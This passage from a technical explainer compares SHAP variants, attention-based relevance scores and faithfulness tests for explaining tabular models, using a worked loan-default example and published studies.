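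Medical data raise the same problem, for example when a patient's systolic blood pressure is combined with another person's diastolic pressure that is higher. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for conditional Shapley values, warns that a model's output for such cases has little practical relevance and can lead to misleading conclusions. In the loan example, the problem disappears if the lender reports the two late-payment columns together, because their combined contribution is again 3.375 − 1.8 = 1.575. Grouping is an obvious solution for identical columns, but less obvious when dozens of account measurements partly overlap.

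*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice between interventional and conditional attributions should depend on the purpose. Interventional attributions are true to the model because they credit only the features it uses, while conditional attributions are true to the data because they spread credit over every feature that carries the relevant information. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) notes that the two agree in general only when the features are independent.

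To test the first purpose, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on loans from the lending site LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by their attributions and set up to ten of them, one at a time, to the average value. Following the interventional ranking reduced the predicted log-odds of default far more than following the other ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's interventional attribution is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the score changes when the feature is set to the average. The experiment confirms that this version describes the model, but not that a real applicant could make the changes.

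In their second test, Chen and colleagues used gene measurements from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a linear model that tends to pick one gene from each group of similar ones. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it also gave credit to genes the model had left out, which would help a researcher looking for genes to test. But interventional attributions had much the same effect when used with a different linear model, which spreads its coefficients over similar genes.

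Conditional attributions may also help detect indirect discrimination. Chen and colleagues used a linear model without body mass index to predict deaths within five years among 25,535 people in a US health survey. When they included body mass index in the explanation, conditional SHAP gave it credit because it correlates with waist size and other features in the model. A lender could similarly check whether a model that excludes a sensitive characteristic still depends on it through other columns. However, adding body mass index to the explanation also shrank the attributions of the other features. The reasons given to an individual applicant would therefore depend on which unused columns the analyst chose to include.

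The interventional version therefore seems the better default for explaining why a particular model rejected a person, provided someone checks for closely related columns. Chen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for most uses of explainable AI.

### KernelSHAP

Most tables have too many coalitions to evaluate them all, and each v(S) is itself an average over the background. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced for models of any kind, evaluates a sample of the coalitions and estimates the attributions by linear regression. Each coalition is one data point. Its inputs are a 1 or a 0 for every feature, depending on whether the feature is in the coalition, and its target is v(S). The coefficients are the Shapley values if every coalition has the weight

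w(S) = (M − 1) / [ (number of coalitions of size |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|) ]

The formula divides by zero for the empty and the full coalition, which amounts to an infinite weight, so the regression must match these two exactly. In the loan example, this fixes the constant at −1.1 and makes the two coefficients add up to 2.6. The other two coalitions, L alone and H alone, have equal weights. Coefficients of 1.35 and 0.80 would fit them perfectly but would add up to only 2.15. The best fit divides the missing 0.45 equally between the two coefficients, which gives 1.575 and 1.025 again.

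Coalitions with almost no features or almost all of them weigh the most, and in these the effect of a single feature is easiest to isolate. With 20 features, a coalition of one feature weighs almost 49,000 times as much as a coalition of ten.

KernelSHAP gives exact values only if it uses every coalition. If it uses a sample, the values depend on which coalitions it draws. According to *PolySHAP* (2026), the most effective improvement so far has been paired sampling, which draws each coalition together with the set of all features it leaves out. *PolySHAP* explains that this works because paired sampling is mathematically equivalent to a regression that also includes a term for every pair of features, so pairwise interactions no longer distort the estimates.

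The larger problem is computing time, since the model has to run on every background row for each coalition. Hwang and colleagues explained 9,000 cases from a credit dataset with 10 features, using up to 1,024 coalitions and 100 background rows. This required up to about 920 million model inputs and took around 24 hours on one graphics processor. That would be fast enough for a lender that only needs reasons for one rejected applicant at a time, but slow for an auditor who wants to check the whole portfolio.

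### TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP is a much faster method for tree-based models, because it uses the structure of the trees and does not need to sample coalitions. A direct calculation takes time proportional to T·L·2^M, where T is the number of trees, L is the largest number of leaves in a tree, and M is the number of features. The algorithm of Lundberg, Erion and Lee reduces this to T·L·D², where D is the maximum depth. The number of features no longer matters much, because only the features on the path to a leaf can affect whether a case reaches it. TreeSHAP took 0.08 seconds to explain one prediction of a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features. In a later paper, Lundberg and colleagues estimated that sampling methods would have needed almost two days of processor time to explain their kidney-disease dataset with little noise, and more than three years to include pairwise interactions.

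TreeSHAP has two forms. The interventional form compares the applicant with one background row at a time. Suppose the background applicant has neither problem. A coalition leads to the leaf for "both problems" only if it contains both L and H, and to the leaf for "late payment only" if it contains L but not H. A short formula gives the Shapley values for each of these conditions, and the algorithm adds the results over all leaves, trees and background rows. The resulting values are exact for that background data.

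In the shap package, the time for this form grows with the number of cases times the number of background rows, so explaining 10,000 applicants against 10,000 others requires 100 million comparisons. Newer algorithms process the two groups separately, so their time grows with the sum of the two numbers, but they need a preparation step that becomes very slow for deep trees. *WOODELF-HD* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) shortened that step. On one large dataset with trees of depth 12, its method took under 2 minutes, compared with 58 minutes for its predecessor. Large backgrounds are therefore becoming practical, and the limit of 100 rows is harder to justify.

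The path-dependent form uses no background data. When it reaches a split on a feature outside the coalition, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training rows that went each way. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) describes this as the form analysts use most, and makes it up to ten times faster on ordinary processors. The method uses a different formula for the Shapley value. If every other feature is known with probability p, the late payment in the loan example adds 1.35·(1−p) + 1.8·p on average. Averaging this over all values of p from 0 to 1 gives 1.575, the Shapley value. For real trees, the algorithm needs only eight values of p to be as accurate as the computer's arithmetic allows. The developers of XGBoost, a popular library for boosted trees, have merged the method.

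Speed does not solve the main problem with the path-dependent form, which is that the result can depend on how the tree arranges its splits. Suppose that late payments and high card use tend to occur together. Half of the applicants have high card use, and 18% of them have a late payment, compared with 2% of the rest. One tree splits on card use first, and another splits on the late payment first. Both give every applicant the loan model's scores, but the attributions for our applicant differ:

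| Method | Late payment | High card use |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree splits on card use first | 1.475 | 1.085 |
| Path-dependent, tree splits on late payment first | 2.055 | 0.505 |
| Interventional, either tree | 1.555 | 1.005 |
| Conditional, either tree | 1.975 | 0.585 |

*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) proves that this can happen with the path-dependent form but not with the other two, because the path-dependent form captures only part of the relationship between the features. In the first tree, the share of late payments is correct for people with high card use, but the tree splits on card use first, without using any information about late payments. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) describes the method as implicitly assuming that the splitting features are independent of the others. The calculation has no random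 error, but it is exact only for a version of v(S) that nobody would choose on its merits. Analysts can easily avoid the problem by supplying background data, which makes the shap package switch to the interventional form.

### Conditional values from a tabular foundation model

Conditional attributions are harder to calculate because they require the expected output for people who share the applicant's known values, and there may be few such people. If the data list income to the exact dollar, our applicant may be the only person with that income. Averaging the output over only the matching rows would then give the applicant's own score, so income alone would seem enough to predict it and would get far too much credit. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) finds that conditional attributions are highly sensitive to such sparse data.

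One solution is to estimate v(S) by regression, because the conditional expectation of the model's output given the features in S is the prediction with the lowest expected squared error. An analyst can train a separate regression model for every coalition, but with 14 features there are 16,384 coalitions. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) uses the tabular foundation model TabPFN because it needs no new training for each coalition.

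One study compared TabPFN with earlier methods on five real datasets. The true attributions for these datasets are unknown, so the study measured how closely each method's estimates of v(S) predicted the model's output, averaged over coalitions (lower is better). On an abalone dataset with strongly correlated measurements, TabPFN scored 1.142, compared with 1.180 for the best earlier method, and took about 4 minutes instead of 12 hours. The times are not strictly comparable because TabPFN ran on a GPU and the earlier method on a CPU. A method that assumed independent features scored 9.144, which shows how much the conditional and interventional versions can differ on such data.

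The advantage was much smaller elsewhere. On a diabetes dataset, TabPFN's best score was 0.125, but plain linear regression reached 0.126 in two seconds. On a wine dataset with a random forest model, Olsen and Christensen describe TabPFN as slightly worse than tree-based regression, but its best score was 0.129, compared with 0.071 for tree-based regression. Several versions of TabPFN did no better there than the method that assumed independence, which scored 0.145. On census data with a boosted-tree model, TabPFN came closer to the tree-based methods and took three days instead of 35.

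Olsen and Christensen attribute the weaker results to the jumps in a tree model's output, which smooth regression methods have trouble following. This makes the approach less useful to lenders and hospitals, since boosted trees are among the models they are most likely to want explained. Three days is also a long time for the 162 census cases in the test. Olsen and Christensen also tried giving TabPFN the full table as context for every coalition and marking the unknown columns as missing. This performed poorly and was slower on the census data. They suspect that TabPFN's pretraining included too few tables with whole columns missing.

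### When SHAP and an additive model agree

A purely additive model has no interactions for interventional SHAP to divide, so the post-hoc explanation matches the intrinsic one except for the choice of zero point. Without its interaction, for example, the loan model is −2 + 1·L + 1.5·H. SHAP gives our applicant 0.9 for the late payment and 0.75 for card use, which are the model's own terms, 1 and 1.5, minus their averages over all applicants, 0.1 and 0.75.

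Bordt and von Luxburg prove that this holds however strongly the features depend on each other, as long as the attributions are interventional. For conditional SHAP, it holds only if the features are independent. With the extra column C, conditional SHAP would divide the 0.9 between L and C, so it would not return the model's terms. Bordt and von Luxburg also tested the result by training an additive model with the InterpretML package and explaining it with the default version of KernelSHAP. The SHAP values for the feature they plotted lay almost exactly on the model's own curve, so sampling error had little effect in this simple case.

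When a model has interactions, SHAP divides each one equally among the features involved, so a three-way interaction adds a third of its value to each feature. A feature the model uses can even get zero if its effects in several interactions cancel out. Because of this division, the same feature value can also get different attributions for different people. In the full loan model, a late payment gets 1.575 for someone with high card use but 1.125 for someone with low card use. These differences appear as vertical scatter on a plot of SHAP values against the feature. An additive model with pairwise terms would show a fixed curve for the late payment and a separate map for its combination with card use.

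Extended versions of SHAP can recover that map. SHAP interaction values, which Lundberg, Erion and Lee introduced for trees, split the applicant's score into 1.35 for the late payment, 0.80 for card use and 0.45 for the combination. When the features are independent, this split matches the purified formula. Bordt and von Luxburg show that such pairwise explanations recover any additive model whose interactions involve at most two features, and that higher-order versions recover more complex models. They also trained a random forest to predict income, and it relied on interactions among many features at once, so a complete explanation of even one prediction would need many terms.

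## How attention weights become feature relevance scores

An attention network computes its weights as part of every prediction, whereas SHAP has to query a model many times or analyse its trees. But the network produces many sets of weights, and someone has to choose a formula that turns them into one score per feature. The formula depends on the architecture, and every formula leaves out some of the ways a feature can influence the prediction.

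### TabNet

Arık and Pfister (2021), in *TabNet*, present a neural network for tables that makes each prediction in several decision steps. At each step, a mask multiplies the features, so the step receives some of them at reduced strength and others not at all. The mask for step i is

M[i] = sparsemax( P[i−1] · hᵢ(a[i−1]) )

where a[i−1] is information from the previous step, hᵢ is a small trained layer that turns it into one number per feature, and P[i−1] is a prior that discourages the network from using the same feature again.

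Sparsemax turns these numbers into weights that sum to one by subtracting the same amount from each and setting any negative results to zero. If a late payment gets 1.2, card use 0.6 and income −0.6, subtracting 0.4 leaves weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The more common softmax, which exponentiates each number and divides by the total, would give 0.58, 0.32 and 0.10. Softmax never produces an exact zero, so only sparsemax can exclude a feature from a step.

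The prior starts at 1 for every feature and then follows the formula

P[i] = (γ − M[1]) · (γ − M[2]) · … · (γ − M[i])

If γ is 1, a feature with a mask of 1 gets a prior of 0 and cannot appear again. A larger γ allows more reuse. With γ = 1.5, the priors after the first step are 0.7 for the late payment, 1.3 for card use and 1.5 for income. If the second step's layer outputs 1, 1 and 0.2 for the three features, multiplying by the priors gives 0.7, 1.3 and 0.3, and sparsemax returns 0.2, 0.8 and 0. The layer's outputs for the late payment and card use were equal, so card use has the larger weight only because the first step used it less. A low weight in a later step therefore doesn't necessarily mean the feature is less relevant.

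Each step processes the masked row x and produces two outputs:

[d[i], a[i]] = fᵢ(M[i] · x)

The vector d[i] contributes to the prediction, and a[i] helps to set the next mask. The network replaces the negative entries of each d[i] with zero, adds up the steps and applies a final linear layer. To get one relevance score per feature, Arık and Pfister weight each mask by the size of its step's output:

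η[i] = sum of the positive entries of d[i]

relevance of feature j = Σᵢ η[i]·Mⱼ[i] / Σₖ Σᵢ η[i]·Mₖ[i]

If η is 3 for the first step and 1 for the second, the late payment gets 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.6 and card use gets 3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.4. Dividing by the total of 4 gives relevance scores of 65% and 35%.

The step weights do not account for the final linear layer. If the two steps use different entries of d, that layer could multiply the first step's output by 0.1 and the second's by 2. The steps would then add 0.3 and 2 to the log-odds, so most of the score would come from the step that relied mainly on card use. Arık and Pfister also acknowledge that a mask weight would correspond to a feature's importance if fᵢ were linear, but that each step processes its features nonlinearly.

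The TabNet paper also says that a feature with a mask of zero should not contribute to the decision. That would be true if every route into the network passed through a mask, but the first mask depends on a[0], which the paper's equations leave undefined. No mask exists at that point, so the first mask can differ between applicants only if a[0] is computed from the complete, unmasked row. The widely used PyTorch implementation of TabNet computes a[0] this way.

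A feature can therefore affect the prediction by changing the masks of other features. Imagine a TabNet with one decision step that doubles the late-payment value it receives. The mask on the late payment is 1 for applicants with high card use and 0.5 for applicants with low card use, for whom the remaining 0.5 is on a column whose value is 0. A late payment then adds 2 to the log-odds of the first group and 1 to those of the second, as in the loan model. Card use determines how much a late payment counts, yet its mask and its relevance score are zero for everyone.

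### FT-Transformer and attention rollout

Gorishniy, Rubachev and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Deep Learning Models for Tabular Data*, adapted the transformer to tables. Their FT-Transformer first turns each feature into a token, which is a vector that represents one input. For a numerical feature with value xⱼ, the token is

Tⱼ = bⱼ + xⱼ·Wⱼ

where bⱼ and Wⱼ are vectors that the model learns for that column. For a categorical feature, the model adds a learned vector for the category to bⱼ. It also adds a summary token that belongs to no feature, and the prediction depends only on this token's final representation.

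In each layer, every token gets three new vectors, called its query, key and value. With these vectors stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the attention step is

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

The product QKᵀ compares each token's query with every token's key. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in each query or key vector, stops the products from growing with d. Softmax turns each token's results into weights, and multiplying by V gives a weighted average of the value vectors. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. The layer adds their combined output to the token's previous representation through the residual path, then passes each token through a small network.

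A model with three layers of eight heads has 24 sets of weights for the summary token alone. Gorishniy and colleagues average them:

p = (1 / (number of heads × number of layers)) · Σ (summary token's weights in each head and layer)

The result p has one entry per feature for a single applicant, and averaging p over many applicants gives a global ranking of features. Gorishniy and colleagues describe this as a heuristic whose main advantage is speed, since it takes one run of the model per row.

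A common alternative to averaging over heads is to take each feature's largest weight across heads, which can change the ranking. Suppose the late payment gets 0.7 in one head and 0.1 in another, card use gets 0.3 and 0.6, and a third feature gets the rest. Averaging ranks card use above the late payment (0.45 against 0.40), but taking the maximum ranks the late payment higher (0.7 against 0.6).

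Both methods miss information that reaches the summary token through another feature's token. In the first layer of a two-layer model, for example, the late-payment token could attend only to card use while the summary token attends only to itself. In the second layer, the summary token could attend only to the late-payment token. Averaging the summary token's weights across the layers gives late payment a score of 0.5 and card use a score of 0, even though the late-payment token carries information about card use by the second layer.

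Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, tries to trace such routes by multiplying the layers' weights. Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, gives the formula as

R = ½(I + A⁽ᴸ⁾) · … · ½(I + A⁽²⁾) · ½(I + A⁽¹⁾)

where A⁽ˡ⁾ is the matrix of head-averaged weights in layer l. The identity matrix I stands for the residual path. In the two-layer example, rollout gives the late payment and card use 0.25 each and leaves 0.5 on the summary token, so card use is no longer missing.

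But rollout treats the residual path and the attention step as equally important in every layer, whatever the sizes of their vectors. Rola also points out that rollout covers only the mixing of tokens and leaves out the output projections, the normalisation and the small network in each layer. In a deep model, the rows of R can also become nearly identical, and rollout then traces every token back to almost the same mixture of features.

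### Rows, columns and groups in TabPFN

TabPFN, the tabular foundation model, is harder to interpret because it also uses attention between rows. The version published in *Nature* in 2025 represents each table cell separately, including those in the training rows, and alternates between two kinds of attention. Attention across columns mixes the features of one applicant, as in FT-Transformer. Attention across rows mixes different applicants' cells in the same column, so the new applicant's cell for card use can take in information from earlier borrowers. Those borrowers' cells may already contain information about their other features and whether they defaulted.

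A weight on the card-use column then refers to both the applicant's own card use and what happened to other people. The weights between rows instead show how much the model drew on each earlier borrower. There is no obvious way to combine the two kinds of weight into one score per feature. Rollout would have to trace routes through every entry in the training table, and a table with 1,000 rows and 20 columns has 20,000 entries.

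TabPFN also encodes small groups of columns as single units to save computation. If late payments and card use are in the same group, they share a single weight, such as 0.7, and there is no way to tell from the weights how much of it belongs to each. SHAP avoids this problem because it changes each input column separately, before the model groups them.

### Why a weight is not a contribution

Even in the simplest case, with one layer, one head and one token per feature, the weights can rank features in the wrong order. Each token's value vector affects the score only after the later layers have converted it into log-odds. Suppose the late payment has a weight of 0.8 and a projected value of 0.1, and card use has a weight of 0.2 and a projected value of 2.0:

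| Feature | Attention weight | Projected value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payment | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| High card use | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.40 |

The late payment has four times the weight of card use but contributes a fifth as much.

Weights also have no sign. If the projected value for card use were −2.0, card use would lower the risk by 0.40, but its weight would still be 0.2. A lender who listed the features with the largest weights as reasons for a denial could therefore list one that counted in the applicant's favour. Weights also don't show how strong the evidence is, because they sum to one whether an applicant's projected values are all near zero or the score is extreme. SHAP values add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score.

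Attention weights are even harder to interpret in deeper models. The residual path carries information forward without any attention weight, so what the summary token learns about a feature at the first layer can stay in its representation even if all its later weights on that feature are zero. After the first layer, a weight on the late-payment token also applies to a mixture of features, as in the two-layer example.

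Analysts can correct part of this by multiplying each weight by the size of its transformed value vector, as Kobayashi and colleagues proposed in 2020. The product is small when a large weight falls on a tiny vector, but it has no sign, and a large vector may point in a direction that has no effect on later layers.

### The dispute over text models

Researchers first argued about these problems in models for text. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks that read a text in both directions before attention assigns each word a weight. The data included film reviews, news articles and hospital discharge summaries from the intensive-care database MIMIC-III. One task was to recognise diabetes from the discharge summaries, which averaged about 2,000 words, and another was to distinguish chronic from acute anaemia.

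Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights were faithful explanations, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction. To test agreement, they compared the weights with gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes with each word. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on the order of every pair of words and 0 if they agree on half. On the anaemia task, τ was about 0.42, so the rankings agreed on roughly 71% of pairs. On a task that separated baseball from hockey posts, τ was about 0.1. Measuring importance by deleting one word at a time gave similar results.

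Agreement was much better when Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with a simple layer that processed each word separately. On the anaemia task, τ rose to 0.81. They suspect that the recurrent network lowers agreement because it mixes information between words before the attention layer weights them, much as a tabular transformer mixes features. They concede that gradients and deletion are not the ground truth and that many irrelevant words could add noise to τ. But gradients and deletion generally agreed better with each other than either did with attention.

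"Attention is not Explanation" tested whether the weights mattered by shuffling each text's weights 100 times while keeping the rest of the trained network fixed. It also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste", but an alternative set highlighted "was" and gave the same prediction. Such alternatives existed for many texts in every dataset. The clearest exception was patients whom the model identified as having diabetes, where shuffling changed the predictions considerably, probably because a few words in the summary were strong evidence of the disease.

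Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison with other importance measures convincing but rejected the argument from alternative weights. The component that computes attention weights is trained together with the rest of the model, but Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights by hand, separately for each text, so no trained model had produced the alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention could be one valid explanation without being the only one.

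"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed four tests. The first gave every word the same weight, to find out whether a task needed attention at all. On one news task, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the learned weights hardly mattered. On the diabetes task it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. The second test compared eight models that differed only in their random starting values. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied widely between these models, which made Jain and Wallace's alternative weights less surprising.

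For a fairer version of the original experiment, they trained a complete second model, the adversary, to imitate the first model's predictions while using different attention weights. On the anaemia task, an adversary with substantially different weights reached an F1 score of 0.942, compared with 0.938 for the original. The weights were harder to change than Jain and Wallace's experiment had suggested, but a trained model could still reach nearly the same predictions with different ones.

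The remaining test used each set of weights to guide a simpler model that processed words separately. If the adversary's weights were as good an explanation as the original ones, Wiegreffe and Pinter argued, they should be equally useful to another model. The results on the hospital tasks, as F1 scores, were:

| Weights given to the simpler model | Diabetes | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 |
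| Learned by the simpler model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| From the original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 |

The original weights were much more useful than the adversary's for diabetes and two sets of film reviews, but not for anaemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute the exception partly to the large share of positive cases in the anaemia data and partly to the adversary's weights being closer to the originals than on the other tasks.

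This is good evidence that the original weights pick out informative words. It is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because words can be useful to a second model even if the first model didn't rely on them. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves say their adversarial models should give pause to anyone who expects attention to give a single faithful explanation. Their defence is strongest for plausible explanations, but a lender that has to report its actual reasons needs faithful ones.

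In the same year, Serrano and Smith (2019) changed the attention weights in trained text classifiers and reached a conclusion between the two in *Is Attention Interpretable?*. Larger weights tended to have larger effects on the prediction, but there were many exceptions, and gradients were often a better guide to which weights mattered. Researchers still cite the reply to justify showing attention weights. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses it to defend highlighting sentences in legal cases, but also checks how the predictions change without them.

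### What the mathematics shows

These experiments could not settle how attention weights relate to other explanations in general. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derived the relationship for a simple text model with one attention layer and a linear output. With a single head, its score is

f = Σ αₜ·uₜ

where αₜ is the weight on token t and uₜ is its projected value. This model is favourable to attention, since the tokens have not yet mixed when attention weights them.

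They compared the weights with LIME, a post-hoc method that replaces random words with a placeholder and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions. For long texts with no repeated words, LIME's score for a token is approximately

1.5 · (αₜ·uₜ − α₀·u₀)

where α₀ and u₀ are the weight and projected value of the placeholder in the same position. If the placeholder contributes nothing, LIME's scores are proportional to weight times value. In the loan example, they would have the same 0.08 to 0.40 ratio as the contributions, while the weights alone give the opposite order. If a token's projected value is zero, αₜ disappears from LIME's score, however large it is.

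The gradient also depends on the projected values and includes the effect of changing the weights. That effect is proportional to αₜ·(uₜ − f). In the loan example, f is 0.48, so the term is negative for the late payment and positive for card use. Shifting more weight to the late payment would lower the score because its value of 0.1 is below the current average, which the attention weights alone don't show.

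Lopardo and colleagues conclude that post-hoc methods can provide more useful information than attention weights, although they consider no existing method entirely satisfactory. Their formulas cover LIME and gradients but not SHAP, and the model they analyze has no residual path. The LIME formula was accurate for texts of a few dozen words, but many tables have fewer columns than that.

"Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations" (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) shows that raw attention weights are not Shapley values, but that attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes between tokens, produces Shapley values within a layer. These values divide up the flow through the pipes, whereas SHAP values divide up the model's prediction, so the two can rank features differently even though both satisfy Shapley's properties.

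An additive model of text gives each word a fixed number of points, perhaps depending on its position, and adds them up. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski et al., 2024) proves that a transformer cannot represent such a model, apart from trivial cases such as a constant output, and this causes problems for both sides.

The proof uses a text that repeats one word. All its tokens have the same value vector, and because the attention weights sum to one, their weighted average is that same vector whether the word appears once or ten times. The output therefore stays the same, whereas an additive model would add points for each repetition. More layers don't help, because every layer averages identical vectors. The proof leaves out positional information, which real transformers use to distinguish the first word from the second. Leemann and colleagues argue that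 this makes little practical difference, and in their experiments, standard transformers with positional information also failed to learn a simple additive rule.

The theorem does not carry over directly to tables, because every row has the same number of columns and each column has its own token. Without its interaction, the loan model is −2 + 1·L + 1.5·H. A transformer of the kind in the proof could give the summary token a value of −6, the late payment 3·L and card use 4.5·H. With a weight of one third on each, these values average to the model's output. An attention readout would score the late payment and card use equally for every applicant, even though their effects differ. Interventional SHAP would recover both terms, apart from the usual shift in the zero point.

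The problem returns when the weights depend on the applicant's values, as they normally do in a trained model. A change in one feature can then alter the weights on all the others, which creates interactions that no single number per feature can fully describe. The earlier example with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 illustrates this if absent tokens are removed, as in text. With only the late payment present, all the weight falls on it and the score is 0.1. With only card use, the score is 2.0. With both, it is 0.48. If the score without any tokens is 0, the results are:

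| Measure | Late payment | High card use |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Weight × value | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Shapley value | −0.71 | 1.19 |

The Shapley value of the late payment is negative because adding it to card use takes weight away from a much larger value, even though the late payment alone raises the score by 0.1. The two Shapley values add up correctly to 0.48, but neither of the other scores can be calculated from them. Leemann and colleagues propose describing each token with two numbers instead, its value and an importance that determines its share of the weight. Here the values are 0.1 and 2.0, and the importances produce weights in a ratio of 4 to 1, which is enough to calculate all three scores.

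They tested this method, called SLALOM, by removing up to ten words from real reviews and using each explanation to predict how the model's output would change. SLALOM's error was up to 70% lower than the next-best method's. But in a test that used only the ranking of the words, SHAP did as well as SLALOM. So, at least for text, SHAP can identify the important inputs even when its scores poorly predict the effect of changing several of them.

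Leemann and colleagues also trained transformers on invented texts in which every occurrence of "perfect" should have added 1.5 to the log-odds. SHAP's attributions were too high for short texts and too low for long ones. This is a serious problem for a researcher who wants to learn about the data. But the transformers had not learned the additive rule, so SHAP may have described the models accurately.

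For a lender with a tabular transformer, the result means that SHAP values can correctly divide an applicant's score among the features but not show how the score would change if the applicant both paid down a card and brought a late account up to date. Pairwise SHAP values would recover some of the missing information. Attention scores that give each feature a single number have the same limit, and they also do not add up to the applicant's score.

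## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Researchers don't know the correct attributions for a large model, so they test faithfulness indirectly. They change a feature, the training data or the model, and check whether the result fits the explanation. The outcome often depends on how they make the change, and some popular tests measure something other than faithfulness.

Local accuracy is easy to check, but it is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. The loan applicant with a late payment and high card use has a score of 1.5, which is 2.6 above the average. SHAP's attributions of 1.575 and 1.025 add up to 2.6, but so do 2.6 and 0, or −7.4 and 10. A program that always gave the whole difference to the first column of the table would have perfect local accuracy, even for a model that never used that column. Faithfulness alone isn't enough either, because, as Günther and colleagues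 point out, an "explanation" that merely repeats the model's prediction is perfectly faithful but useless.

### Deleting features

A deletion test starts with a ranking of one row's features by attribution. The tester replaces the top feature with a neutral value, records the model's new output, then replaces the next feature as well, and continues down the ranking. If the ranking is faithful, the output should change sharply at the start. Some testers begin with the lowest-ranked feature instead, so the output should hardly change until the end. Both versions produce a curve, which testers usually reduce to a single number, such as the area under it.

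The difficulty is choosing the neutral value. For the applicant with both problems, three reasonable choices give these results:

| Replacement value | Fall in score without the late payment | Fall in score without high card use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for either feature | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Average of all applicants (0.1 and 0.5) | 1.8 | 1.25 |
| Average of approved applicants (0.1 and 0.1) | 1.8 | 2.25 |

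SHAP ranks the late payment first when the background is all applicants, so it passes the test that uses their average and fails the other two. When the background is approved applicants, SHAP ranks card use first, so it fails the test that uses the average and passes the other two. The test mostly measures whether the explanation and the tester used similar reference points.

The average may also be an impossible value, such as 0.1 late payments. The loan formula can still use 0.1, but a decision tree that splits at 0.5 treats it as 0, so the score falls by 2 instead of 1.8. The average card use of 0.5 is exactly on the split, so deleting card use lowers the score by 2.5 or not at all, depending on which way the software sends ties.

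Overlapping columns cause a different error. Suppose the model counts a late payment if either of two credit bureaus reports one, and both do. If the tester deletes only one feature at a time, neither bureau's column seems to matter, because the other is still there. Deleting both lowers the score by 2, and if the deletions accumulate, that whole effect appears when the second column is deleted.

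### Removing features and retraining

Deletion can also produce rows unlike any in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. To avoid this, some researchers remove the top-ranked features from the whole dataset, train a new model on the remaining columns and measure the drop in accuracy. A large drop is supposed to confirm the ranking.

But the explanation was about the original model, and this test measures a retrained one. If a credit file has two identical late-payment columns and the original model used only one, removing that column doesn't reduce performance, because the retrained model can use the other. The explanation fails the test even though it identified the right column.

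Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, define the property that retraining measures. A feature is irrelevant in their risk-based sense if the lowest achievable average loss is the same without it. This kind of irrelevance depends on the data, the loss and the type of model, but not on any particular trained model. They prove that, for a flexible enough type of model and a loss that rewards accurate probabilities, a feature is irrelevant in this sense exactly when it adds no information about the outcome beyond what the other columns provide. Retraining could therefore help a hospital decide which measurements to stop collecting, but it is a poor way to check why an existing model gave a patient a high score.

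### Correlating attributions with output changes

Another common test replaces each feature separately, records how much the output changes, and calculates the correlation between these changes and the attributions. A correlation of 1 means that they rise and fall together, and −1 means that one rises as the other falls. With only two features, the correlation must be 1 or −1 unless there is a tie. SHAP with all applicants as the background gets 1 if the tester replaces features with the applicants' average values, and −1 if the tester uses zeros. Multiplying every attribution by ten would leave the result unchanged, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

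In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) applied this test and a deletion test to 32 classification datasets. They trained a logistic regression, a random forest and a boosted-tree model on each dataset. For each class, they explained up to five cases that all three models predicted correctly and up to five that all three got wrong. They used KernelSHAP, LIME and feature ablation to produce the explanations. For tables, LIME alters a row's values at random instead of replacing words. Feature ablation replaces each feature with its average and uses the change in output as the attribution.

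Pereira and colleagues sorted the results into ten groups by the models' predictive performance. The table gives the range of the group averages for correctly predicted cases. The last column shows how much an explanation changed after small random changes to the input.

| Method | Correlation (higher is better) | Deletion score (lower is better) | Sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
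| LIME | −0.08 to 0.28 | 0.30 to 0.63 | 0.12 to 0.45 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.28 to 0.57 | 0.29 to 0.63 | 0.99 to 1.40 |
| Feature ablation | 0.81 to 0.94 | 0.28 to 0.64 | 0.07 to 0.64 |

Feature ablation easily scores best on the correlation test, but Pereira and colleagues note that the method works in much the same way as the test. The three methods are almost tied on the deletion test, even though LIME's attributions hardly correlate with the output changes. Both tests are supposed to measure faithfulness, but only the correlation test would give someone choosing an explanation method a clear winner.

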